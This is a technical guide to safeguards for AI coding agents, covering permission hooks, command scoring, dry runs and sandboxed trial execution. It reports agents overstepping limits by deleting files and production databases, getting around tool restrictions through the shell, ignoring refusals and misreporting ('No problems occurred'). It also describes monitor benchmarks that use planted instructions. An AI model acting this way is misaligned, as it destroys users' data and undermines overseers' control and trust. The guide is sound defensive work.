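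Rehearsing a task under the limits can prevent much of this. Davidovich and colleagues predicted which tasks the limits would disrupt by running each task's known solution under them before testing any agent. On the 32 tasks where the standard solution broke, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 where it still worked, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The booking company can do the same by repeating last month's release on staging by hand, from the agent's restricted account, and noting every step that fails. Some of those steps will need a slightly wider permission, which should expire when the release is over. Others, like the production migration, can stay with the release job.

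## Blocking a command at the moment of execution

Even with narrow permissions, the booking company's agent can do a lot of damage. It can delete source files not yet committed to Git, or empty the staging database an hour before a demonstration. The release job, which holds the production password, will run any migration file it receives. Interlocks can reduce this risk.

### Where the check can sit

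There are four places where the owner can set a condition for running a command. One is a hook, a program that the harness runs automatically at a set point, here before each command.

| Place | Information available | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The whole conversation, including what the user wants | Nothing; the model may or may not comply | Anything |
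| A hook in the harness | The command's text, the current folder, and whatever the hook looks up | Any command that goes through the harness | What a script does once it is running |
| The operating system | The account, and each file or network address a program opens | Access by any program under that account, including scripts the agent wrote | Mistakes inside folders the agent may change |
| The service that receives the command | The login, the exact request and the current data | Any request, from a person or an agent | Damage outside the service |

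*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. It advises against relying on an agent to respect physical limits. The equipment's firmware or control library should enforce them, and if neither does, the tool that the agent calls must. The paper also recommends marking equipment as busy and rejecting further commands to it, because an agent can send several calls at once. The booking company's release job needs a similar lock, so that a second migration can't start while the first is running.

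Most setups will need both a hook and a check at the service. A hook takes an afternoon to write and can test almost anything. A check at the service is harder to get around, but the owner can use only the settings the provider offers.

### One hook, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes `git reset --hard`, which throws away all uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. The harness pauses and passes the command to the hook, which works like this:

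```
when the agent proposes a command:
    work out what the command would change
    if a deny rule applies:         block it and give the reason
    else if an allow rule applies:  run it
    else:                           ask the approver

if any step fails or takes too long: block the command
```

The hook checks deny rules first because allow rules tend to be broad. For example, the owner may have allowed all Git commands in the project folder to avoid constant prompts. If the hook checked that rule first, it would allow a Git reset that discards work without reaching the rule against it. Commands that match neither kind of rule go to the approver, which may be a person or a model.

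The last line of the pseudocode is easy to forget. If a hook requests the newest backup from the backup service and gets no answer because the service is down, it must not approve the command. The harness may also run the command if the hook crashes. The owner can test this by breaking the hook on purpose and proposing a harmless command.

The explanation a hook returns when it blocks a command also affects what the agent does next. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, points out that warnings from older database tools often included the option for skipping them. He links this practice to a case in which a request for one new field ended with 87 dropped tables. A better refusal gives the safe next step, such as committing the changes, and leaves out how to override the block.

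### Scoring a command without running it

Rules that match a command's text miss other commands that have the same effect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, therefore built a check that analyses what a shell command would do and where. It rewrites the command in a standard form, splits it into its parts, and scores four things: the kind of operation, the files it touches, any match with a list of 139 risky patterns, and suspicious structure. It then adds them up:

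score = 0.3 × operation + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. In between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough by itself, such as a write to a protected file. Otherwise it sends the command to a language model. One example command in the paper scored 0.60 for its operation and zero on everything else, for a total of 0.18, so it went to the model, which correctly blocked it. If CARE can't parse a command that contains high-risk terms, it blocks the command without using the model.

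Reading an ordinary system file gets a low file score and writing to it gets a high one, while files that contain secrets score high either way. When Liu and colleagues removed the file score from the version without the language model, the share of dangerous commands caught fell from 75.91% to 52.73%.

The main test used 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous. The full version of CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and blocked 3 of the 329 harmless ones. It took 2.32 milliseconds on average, because only 23 commands went to the model. In a separate test on 300 harmless tasks, agents completed 65.33% with or without CARE.

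With a stricter lower limit of 0.10 instead of 0.15, the version without the model caught more dangerous commands (96.82%), but it also blocked 23.10% of harmless ones, enough that most people would turn it off.

When dangerous commands are rare, even a false-block rate below 1% produces many mistaken blocks. In an example from Liu and colleagues with 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of the dangerous commands, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its blocks would therefore be mistakes.

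The language model has drawbacks too. In the main test, it reversed three of the fixed rules' six mistaken blocks, which is too few to rule out chance. The team also tested 600 commands that a model had written in response to malicious prompts. With no check, 74.83% ran successfully in an isolated test system. The fixed rules alone cut this to 37.33%, but adding the model raised it to 52.50% because the model released commands that the rules had flagged. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did so partly because the same model had written the commands. They recommend the version without a model for anyone who puts preventing harm ahead of convenience.

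CARE judges each command separately. It checks where file paths lead but doesn't otherwise examine the state of the machine, so it would give `git reset --hard` the same score in a clean folder as in one with a week of uncommitted work.

### One command, two right answers

The same problem arises in factories. An operator may set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute while its light curtain, a safety sensor made of light beams, is clear. If someone is standing in the beams, the interlock must refuse the same command. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, built 15 such pairs, each with one command and two machine states that require opposite answers. A model got credit for a pair only if both answers were right.

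An approver that reads only the command receives the same input in the safe state and the unsafe one, so it can't tell them apart. Guessing doesn't help. If the approver allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe state and 1 − q in the unsafe one, so on average it gets q + (1 − q) = 1 of the two answers right, whatever q is.

The team gave four models the command alone, then added the safety rules, then the current state of the machine. These are the pairs each model got right, out of 15:

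| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Without the state, the models solved three pairs by luck, because their answers to identical prompts varied. To check that the models used the state, Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states in each pair. Mistral Small then reversed its answers correctly in 14 pairs and Qwen in 11.

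Given only the commands, neither Mistral Small nor Mistral 7B could tell safe cases from unsafe ones, but ordinary accuracy would have hidden this. Of the 50 cases in the full test, 33 were unsafe, so Mistral Small scored 66% by refusing everything and Mistral 7B scored 34% by allowing everything.

Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, and didn't execute any commands on real or simulated equipment. They also tested fairly small models, so the last column is a poor guide to how well current large models would use the state. But a larger model doesn't help if the state is missing, because the argument about identical inputs applies to any model.

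A plain program that applied the rules solved all 15 pairs. The same rules defined the right answers, so this isn't an independent result, but it does show that checking an exact condition doesn't require a language model. A hook can look up the state and apply the condition in ordinary code.

### Four conditions worth checking

**Uncommitted work.** Between 25 April and 8 May 2026, three users independently reported that Claude Code had destroyed uncommitted work with Git commands, according to yurukusa, in *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*. A hook can prevent this by checking what would be lost:

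```
before a command that discards changes:
    list the unsaved changes and files it would destroy,
        including files that Git ignores
    if the list is not empty: block ("commit or copy these first")
```

Git's normal status report leaves out ignored files, which often include a project's password file. If the user does want to discard work, the hook can copy the affected files to a folder that the agent can't change and then let the command run.

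**A recent backup that works.** The release job can apply this check before it touches production:

```
before a production migration:
    find the newest backup in the backup service's own records
    if it is more than an hour old: block
    if no test has restored this backup successfully: block
```

A backup may turn out to be empty or incomplete when someone needs it. The booking company's database is small, so the release job can restore the backup to a scratch server and compare its number of bookings with production's. The job should record the result somewhere the agent can't write.

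**Where a deletion takes effect.** In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent was making eleven repairs to software for analysing stock-options data. The developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and the first ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, it had to replace an old test folder containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files.

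According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote its own cleanup script. The script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, but it followed junctions, which are a different kind of link. In 103 seconds it deleted the live files as well as the 7,332 files the agent meant to delete. It also destroyed the local Git history, so Git could still list 7,221 files but not restore them. All of this comes from the developer's own post, which has since disappeared.

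A check for this kind of accident has to look inside the folder as well as at its path:

```
before a deletion:
    follow every link in the path to the real location
    if that is outside the permitted folder: block
    search the folder for links of any kind that lead outside it
    if there are any: block ("remove the links first")
```

The agent had chosen the right folder to delete, so the first two steps would have let the deletion through. Even the full check might not have run, because a hook would have received only a command to start a script. The operating system could have stopped the deletion more reliably. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete anything in the live folder, the script would have failed at the first live file.

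A post on OpenAI's forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, gives another reason to place this check close to the deletion. A Codex agent tried to remove a small temporary folder and apparently deleted the whole workspace. The user suspects that the folder's name was lost as the command passed through several shells. If so, a hook that read the original command would have found the correct folder name and approved the command. The owner can avoid this by giving the agent a small deletion tool that resolves the path, checks the result, and deletes exactly what it checked.

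In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reportedly emptied the production database of a developer's personal website. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer had given the agent access to production. The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a database management tool, and ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure. For the comparison, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes at the start of every run without asking. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

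Prisma cleared all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated migration files. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that two tables disappeared because those files didn't include them. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 tool listings, although the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

People make this mistake too. Two Railway customers lost production tables to the same command: azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, and bushmasterhtps, in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*. The name of the command suggests a harmless comparison, so a rule based on names would probably allow it. The hook has to find out where each address leads:

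```
before a command that opens a database:
    collect every database address in the command and its settings
    ask each server which environment it belongs to
    if any answer is missing or is not "staging": block
```

The check needs every address because the main one may be correct while the shadow address points to production. To make each database identifiable, the owner can add a one-row table containing the word "staging" or "production". Anyone who refreshes staging with a copy of production must then correct that row, or the check will identify staging as production. The release job runs the same check but expects "production".

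All four checks leave a gap between the check and the command running. For example, a colleague might save a file just after the hook has looked for uncommitted work. Taukoor and colleagues list this gap among the problems to solve in a real installation. It lasts a fraction of a second if the command runs immediately, but it could last twenty minutes if a person has to approve the command first, so the hook should repeat its checks after the approval. A database server can close the gap completely by locking the table before the check and releasing it after the change.

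### Building the check into the tool or the service

Some tools now include their own checks for agents. Prisma (2025) announced that its command-line program recognises popular coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, and requires explicit permission before it resets a database for them. Prisma (2026) extended this check to the command that updates a database's structure even if data is lost. These checks help only with commands whose danger the developers anticipated, and developers could easily overlook a comparison command that can empty a database.

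Madden, writing on Prisma's blog, argues for removing the dangerous operations. Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. It plans a migration offline by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure. Each database stores a marker with its current version, and Prisma 8 won't run a migration planned for a different one. To add a column, it first checks that the column is missing, then adds it and checks that it exists. If the final check fails, the database stays as it was.

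This suits the booking company's new column, but the marker records only a version. If staging and production are at the same version, a migration meant for one will also run on the other, so the release job still has to identify the server. Madden offers no measurements and concedes that no tool can stop a process with the database credentials from opening its own connection.

A service can apply its checks to every connection. Three kinds are common:

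- **Deletion protection** is useful only if the agent's login can't turn it off. Otherwise it adds just one more step.
- **Delayed deletion**, which Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS incident, helps only if someone notices in time, so the service should notify a person immediately.
- **Protected branches** are a setting on code-hosting sites. The site rejects direct changes to a chosen branch, usually the one from which the company releases, and can require a review and passing tests first. The agent can still do as it likes on a branch of its own. The setting doesn't protect files on the agent's machine, so uncommitted work still needs the hook.

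### The same interlocks for people and agents

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote and ran recipes for a sputtering system, a vacuum machine that builds mirrors from layers a few nanometres thick or less. Of the 17 tools for working with the machine, twelve only read information, four check, upload, start or abort a recipe, and one sends commands directly to a device. The agent's access key didn't include that last tool.

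The machine's control software enforces the limits in five ways. The agent server starts only if the licence includes it. Each access key has a permission level, and a site-wide ceiling can lower the level of every key. The software checks each command against the key's level before passing it on. Finally, the agent's commands follow the same path as those from the operators' control panels, so the machine's interlocks apply to both.

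The interlocks protected the machine but could not check whether a recipe would produce a good mirror. The agent's first two finished mirrors had layer periods about 20% too large, although the recipe had passed every check. Two rounds of measurement and correction reduced the error to 0.79%, within the 3% limit. One run went through all its steps with no mirror blank in the holder, because the machine has no sensor to detect one. Before the mirror runs began, a researcher found that the configuration had the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped, which the safety checks could not detect. The booking company's interlock would have the same problem if the environment row in its database were wrong.

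Penkov and colleagues recorded 16 defects and attributed none to the agent, though they list several poor decisions it made. Some of the defects and hazards they describe would also cause problems in a harness. The software reported a command as accepted before the interlocks had checked it, and a refusal appeared only in the event log. It also silently discarded one incorrectly formatted command, so the caller treated a power supply as on when it was off. An agent therefore has to read the machine's state after every command meant to change it.

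When the software reconnects after losing its connection, it repeats only read requests, because a command that changes something may already have run. If the booking company's migration times out, the release job should check whether the new column exists before trying again.

The agent also didn't always stop after a refusal. When the machine rejected three uploads because it was under local control, the agent kept checking whether remote control had returned, although its instructions were to stop.

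The evidence comes from one machine and four scored mirrors. Nobody tried to break the safeguards. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software.

Having people and agents use the same release path is still a sensible design for the booking company. The owner's release button and the agent's release request can start the same job, which identifies the server, checks the backup, confirms that the migration has run on staging, and takes the lock. Every ordinary release then runs these checks, so the staff will notice and repair one that starts blocking everything. A check that has stopped blocking anything is harder to notice, so the owner has to look for that separately.

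## Dry runs and trial execution

The interlocks in the booking company's release job catch mistakes that someone has thought of, such as the wrong server or an old backup. A migration could pass all of them and still lose two hundred bookings. The owner can find out in advance only by seeing what the migration would do.

A dry run usually requires one extra command-line option, but it shows only what the tool's developers chose to report. A trial execution actually runs the command, but in an isolated copy of the system, and someone then keeps or discards the result.

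### What built-in previews leave out

The build tool make runs commands that a project lists in its Makefile, and `make -n` prints those commands without running them. If the "clean" entry contains `rm -rf build`, the owner can see what would be deleted, but if it contains `./cleanup.sh`, the output shows only the script's name. According to the GNU make manual, even with `-n`, make runs any line that starts with a plus sign or contains `$(MAKE)`, as well as any commands needed to update included makefiles. A hook that allows every `make -n` as a harmless preview would let the agent run those commands too.

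`git clean -n` checks the actual folder and lists what `git clean` would delete. It leaves out files that Git ignores unless the command includes `-x`, and untracked folders unless it includes `-d`. An agent that previews with `git clean -n` and then runs `git clean -fdx` will also delete any ignored files and untracked folders that the preview left out, so the preview needs the same `-d` and `-x` options as the real command. By default, `git clean` won't delete anything without `-f` or the interactive option `-i`, but this rarely stops an agent, because it can add the flag itself.

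The copying tool rsync has a similar option, `--dry-run`, which compares the source with the destination and, together with `-v`, lists the files rsync would copy. If the command also includes `--delete`, the list shows which files would be deleted from the destination. This helps catch a wrong path, which can produce an unexpectedly long list of deletions. Because the dry run doesn't write any files, it can't show that the destination's disk will fill up halfway through the copy.

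Many commands in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, accept a `-WhatIf` option, which makes them print what they would do and to what target instead of performing the operation. For a folder, `Remove-Item -Recurse -WhatIf` names only the folder, not the files inside it or any links among them that lead elsewhere. Support for `-WhatIf` depends on whoever wrote the command. A script can accept the option and still start an external program that makes real changes.

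Kubernetes, which runs applications across a group of machines, has a more thorough preview. In a server-side dry run, the server fills in missing settings, checks the request against its rules and returns the finished object without storing it, according to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019). Companies can attach their own checking programs to the server, and some of these might make changes whenever they receive a request. The design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576* therefore has the server reject any dry run that would involve a program that doesn't support dry runs.

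During a dry run the server stores nothing, so the software that would normally start the new version is not triggered. The Knative project, which makes an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, warns that a dry run starts no programs and contacts no external systems. A release can therefore pass the dry run even if its program crashes on startup.

A database transaction shows more of what a migration will do, because the server actually makes the change. The release job can open a transaction, run the migration, count the rows and then cancel everything with `ROLLBACK`. This works for most structural changes in PostgreSQL. In MySQL, a structural change becomes permanent as soon as it runs, so `ROLLBACK` would not undo it. Even in PostgreSQL, adding a column locks the table until the transaction ends, so if the owner tries this on the live database and leaves the transaction open,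 nobody can book.

### Why Terraform has to apply the plan someone reviewed

Terraform, developed by HashiCorp, sets up servers, networks and databases at cloud providers. Its users write configuration files that describe what should exist, and Terraform records the real objects it manages in a state file. According to HashiCorp's reference page *terraform plan command*, the command reads the current condition of those objects, compares it with the configuration and lists the changes that would make the objects match.

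The list of planned changes needs careful reading. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, someone changes one setting of an object that Terraform can't update in place. The plan's summary is "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", because Terraform will delete the object and create a new one. The object is a randomly generated name, so nothing is lost, but a database replaced this way would be empty.

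A Terraform plan doesn't show values that the cloud provider assigns later, and marks them "known after apply" instead. The option `-refresh=false` saves time because it makes Terraform skip reading the real objects, but the plan may then be wrong because it misses changes made outside Terraform.

To make sure that the reviewed plan is the one Terraform carries out, the owner has to save it:

```
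terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

Without the file name in the last line, Terraform would make a new plan and prompt for approval before applying it. With `-auto-approve`, it would apply the new plan without prompting. An owner who reads a plan at noon and lets the agent run `terraform apply -auto-approve` at three has authorized a new plan without reviewing it.

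HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing it a saved plan file as approval and applies the plan without prompting for confirmation. An agent that can both create and apply a plan file can therefore make changes without anyone's approval. The release job should hold the cloud credentials and check that the file's fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents) matches that of the plan the owner reviewed. The file can also contain passwords in readable form, so it doesn't belong in Git or in the agent's conversation.

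The state or configuration may change between a plan's review and its release. In *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, on HashiCorp's forum, kansberry asked how Terraform detects this. According to the answer, every state file has an identifier for its series and a serial number that rises with each new version. Terraform copies both into the saved plan and applies the plan only if they match the latest state file. Terraform also rejects a plan if the configuration no longer matches the one used to create it. *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply* (Satish B, 2026) describes this error during an automated release.

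The serial number changes only when Terraform writes a new state file. If a colleague later enlarges the database on the cloud provider's website, the number stays the same and the noon plan still passes this test. The owner should therefore apply a plan soon after reviewing it and keep people from making changes outside Terraform. If too much time has passed, it is safest to make a new plan and review that one.

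### A correct plan from the wrong records

On 26 February 2026, Terraform destroyed the live platform of DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes what he and Claude Code did that led to this in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

He wanted to move a second project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, though Claude Code had advised keeping the two separate. He had also just changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of existing objects and planned to create everything from scratch.

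In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. The preview revealed the problem, but he had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan while he was still wondering about the number. He stopped it after it had created some duplicates. According to HashiCorp's support pages, an unexpected plan indicates a mismatch between the configuration, the real infrastructure and Terraform's records. In this case, the cause was missing records.

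Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it to compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing. When deleting the duplicates individually became difficult, the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, saying this would be cleaner because Terraform had created them, and Grigorev saw the proposal and let the agent run the command.

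`terraform destroy` deletes everything in Terraform's records, and the records now described the course platform. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. AWS still had a copy that customers can't see and restored it after 24 hours. Grigorev upgraded his support contract to get help that night, and the extra 10% in his title refers to that upgrade.

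Terraform made no error in this sequence. Reading the real objects before the deletion couldn't have helped, because they all existed and matched the records. A saved destroy plan would have shown the live database by name, provided somebody read it. Grigorev was only half watching by then, so a program would have checked the plan more reliably. Terraform can export a saved plan in a machine-readable format that lists the planned actions for each object. The release job can use this export to block any plan that deletes a database, even if the plan would then replace it. For a cleanup like Grigorev's, the job could also require that every object marked for deletion was created that evening.

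Grigorev blames himself, not the agent. He now reads every plan and runs the Terraform commands himself. He moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a job creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. This takes 20 to 30 minutes and leaves him with a recent copy of production.

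### Running a command before deciding on it

Terraform can plan its changes because its users describe the result they want. Nothing similar exists for an arbitrary shell command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, therefore built Caper, which runs each command first and decides afterwards whether to keep what it did:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment that holds the project and has no network connection.
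2. It runs the command there and records which files the command reads or changes, which programs it starts and where it tries to connect. The agent doesn't see any output yet.
3. It condenses this record into a short report. The report covers lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and reads of files that hold passwords or keys. For small text files, it includes the old and new text.
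4. A language model reads the report together with the user's task, the conversation and the command, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise it discards the container, starts a new one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two copies of a project. In each, the user asks the agent to remove old build files and rebuild, and the agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`. In the first copy, "clean" deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. Caper's report would list the deleted source files, and the approver could block the command and restore them. In the second copy, "clean" deletes only the `build/` folder, which the next step recreates, so the report would show changes only to build files.

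In this case `make -n` would also have shown the deletion, because it is written in the Makefile. It wouldn't have helped with another command from the tests, `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`. That script read the project's password file and tried to connect to the internet, though its name suggests that it checks the project's dependencies. The approver blocked the command because there was no reason for a dependency check to do either. Caper's raw record of the run was 165 KB, and the report was 3.4 KB.

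### How much harm Caper prevented

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark that gives agents development work that can go wrong in a specific way, such as by leaking a password or weakening a security control. In 275 of the tasks, a file or a tool's output contains planted instructions. In 174, the request is reasonable but the agent may make a mistake. In the other 233, the user explicitly asks for something that the project's state shows to be dangerous.

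They also built a second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects. The user asks the agent to do a harmless job by running a particular tool. In the 102 dangerous tasks, the tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The code that does the damage may be in a plain script, run through a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program without source code. Each dangerous task also has a harmless version with the same request and command, where blocking the command is always a mistake.

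GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent model for all the tasks in the table. The comparison included CARE, the command checker described earlier, and Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves commands based on the text of the session. It also included YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

| Safeguard | SABER: ended in harm | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext: harmless twins blocked |
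|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The team also tested three models trained to classify unsafe content or actions. Across all six existing systems, harm ranged from 14.8% to 21.2% on SABER and from 35.3% to 94.1% on YoloFS-Ext.

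These systems differ in more than what their approvers see, so a second comparison is more informative. Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper and kept the agent and the approver's model the same. On SABER, 10.0% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% with the built-in classifier. On YoloFS-Ext, the shares were 6.9% and 62.7%. A large gap is to be expected on YoloFS-Ext, because the benchmark was designed to hide the damage from anyone who reads only the command.

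On SABER, the share of tasks the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with Caper, while the share it declined or paused before any harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Caper also reduced some types of harm more than others. Leaks fell from 27.2% of the relevant tasks to 4.3%, but destruction of data fell only from 27.3% to 14.3%, about the same as with auto mode (13.0%). Caper's benefit is therefore much smaller than the overall figure suggests for a company mainly worried about its database.

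The team also revised SABER's scoring because the original program had flagged harmless actions, such as writing a script to a file. With the original scoring, Caper's harm rate was 9.0% and the best existing system's was 16.0%, so the ranking doesn't depend on the revision. Each system attempted each task only once.

### Predicting the effects or observing them

Asking a model to predict a command's effects would be easier than running every command in a sandbox, which takes some engineering. Wu and colleagues tried prediction on YoloFS-Ext. Before each command ran, a model read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep, and wrote down what it expected to happen. The approver received this prediction instead of Caper's report.

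| What the approver received | Ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, with observed effects but no file contents | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predictions prevented slightly more harm than observation did, by only four tasks out of 102, but they did not change the false-block rate. With a prediction, the approver blocked every harmless compiled program, because the model couldn't read the code and had to guess what it would do. It also blocked about half of the harmless scripts and Makefiles, which the model could read. Users would soon switch off an approver that blocks 61.8% of ordinary commands. When the approver instead observed a harmless program running, it usually found no remaining reason for suspicion.

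The last row shows why the report includes old and new text. Without that text, a deleted file would still be obvious, but if a tool replaced source code with a comment, the report would show only that the file's size changed.

The approver did even better without the conversation. Given only the command and its observed effects, it let harm through in 1.0% of dangerous tasks and blocked no twins. One possible reason is that it had used the conversation to excuse the damage. It can judge YoloFS-Ext tasks without knowing the request because no user in them ever asks to delete the file that the tool destroys. In ordinary work, an approver needs to know the request, since the user may want a folder deleted.

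Better evidence also didn't make up for a weaker model. With a less capable approver, observed effects cut the false-block rate from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker approver may have blocked fewer actions overall, including some it should have blocked.

### Reviewing or undoing changes afterwards

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, which has the agent work on a staged version of the user's files. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent a summary of what changed. If the agent sees unexpected damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot. The original files don't change until the user reviews and accepts the changes. YoloFS also prompts the user about access to sensitive files while the agent works.

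The design came from an analysis of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. Of the reports in the first two groups, 44% involved writing to files, such as replacing source code with placeholders, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. Harm reached outside the project folder in 42%. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the home directory instead, because the shell uses `~` as an abbreviation for that directory.

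In 68% of the reports that included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Among reports that mentioned recovery, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of the data, and another 29% described substantial work to restore it. People are more likely to post about disasters than about a file they restored in a minute, so these figures can't show how often agents cause permanent damage.

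The causes are more useful for choosing a safeguard. In 77 of the 290 reports, an agent used a shell command to get around a restriction on the harness's own file tools, for example by reading a forbidden file with `cat`. In 52, a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. Sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or still allowed damage contributed to 41. Zhong and colleagues used an agent to label most of the reports, but checked its labels by hand.

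In a test by YoloFS's developers, agents using it noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the damage appeared to fit the task, so only the user's final review could stop it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less attention from the user.

Wu and colleagues took a less favorable view. In their 102 runs of dangerous tasks, the agent undid something in 66, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. They conclude that someone other than the agent should judge the changes before they take effect. The comparison is a little unfair because they measured the staged files before any user had reviewed them. The results show that agents often miss damage, but they don't show how many of the remaining cases a person would have caught.

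A review at the end also requires one person to read all the changes from a long session, and people often read previews badly. Leaks are an even harder problem, because a file system can hold back a changed file but can't take back a password the agent has already sent.

GoEX, a 2024 system by Patil, Zhang and colleagues, relies more heavily on undo. As Wu and colleagues describe it, GoEX lets actions run, limits how much damage they can do, and leaves a person to check the results afterwards. This suits actions that can be fully reversed, such as adding a label to an issue, better than it suits changes to a booking system. If a migration deletes some bookings at nine and the owner notices at noon, other customers may have reserved the same times by then, in which case restoring the old rows would create double bookings.

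### Where trial execution stops working

Caper can only roll back its own container, so it could not undo a change that a command made to the production database during a trial. Wu and colleagues therefore turned off the network. Caper can still detect that a command tried to connect, but not what the command would have done once connected. They suggest sending traffic through a program that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. A real deployment could also allow connections to sites where developers download packages.

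A single run may also be misleading. A script can behave differently on the first of the month, and a malicious one can detect a sandbox and wait. An attacker could also spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless, or plant text in a file so that it appears in the report the approver reads. Neither benchmark includes attackers who adapt to Caper in these ways. Caper at least keeps the result of the run it observed, so an approved command doesn't run a second time. By contrast, if the owner tries a migration on a copy and then runs it on production, the second run may differ from the first.

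Most of the delay comes from the model that approves commands, which took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about as long as it took without the report. The sandbox added roughly half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. SABER tasks needed about ten decisions each, so approval took around 40 seconds per task. It also raised the cost per task from 0.6 cents to 1.9 cents. These were small projects, and a snapshot of a large database would take longer.

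### The booking company's migration on a copy

In one of Caper's test cases, the user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, which carried out the database migration but also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because data was disappearing without a backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script.

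The file's size revealed the dropped table only because the tool also ran a command that frees unused space. The database was SQLite, which keeps everything in one file and normally doesn't shrink that file when someone drops a table. The booking company's database is on a separate server, so a report on the project's files would show no change. Counting rows is more reliable than checking file sizes.

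Suppose the new column holds a contact email for each booking. The agent writes a migration that creates a new table by matching bookings with customer records, then replaces the old table with the new one. This works on staging because every test booking has a customer record. In production, people who booked by telephone have no customer record, so the new table leaves out their bookings.

The release job already restores the newest backup to a scratch server to test it, and it can try the migration on the same copy:

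```
restore the newest backup to a scratch server
    that can't reach production or the email service
count the rows in every table
compute a checksum for every existing column
run the migration file
count the rows and compute the checksums again
if a row count or an old column's checksum changed: block and report it
store the results with the migration file's fingerprint
delete the scratch copy
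```

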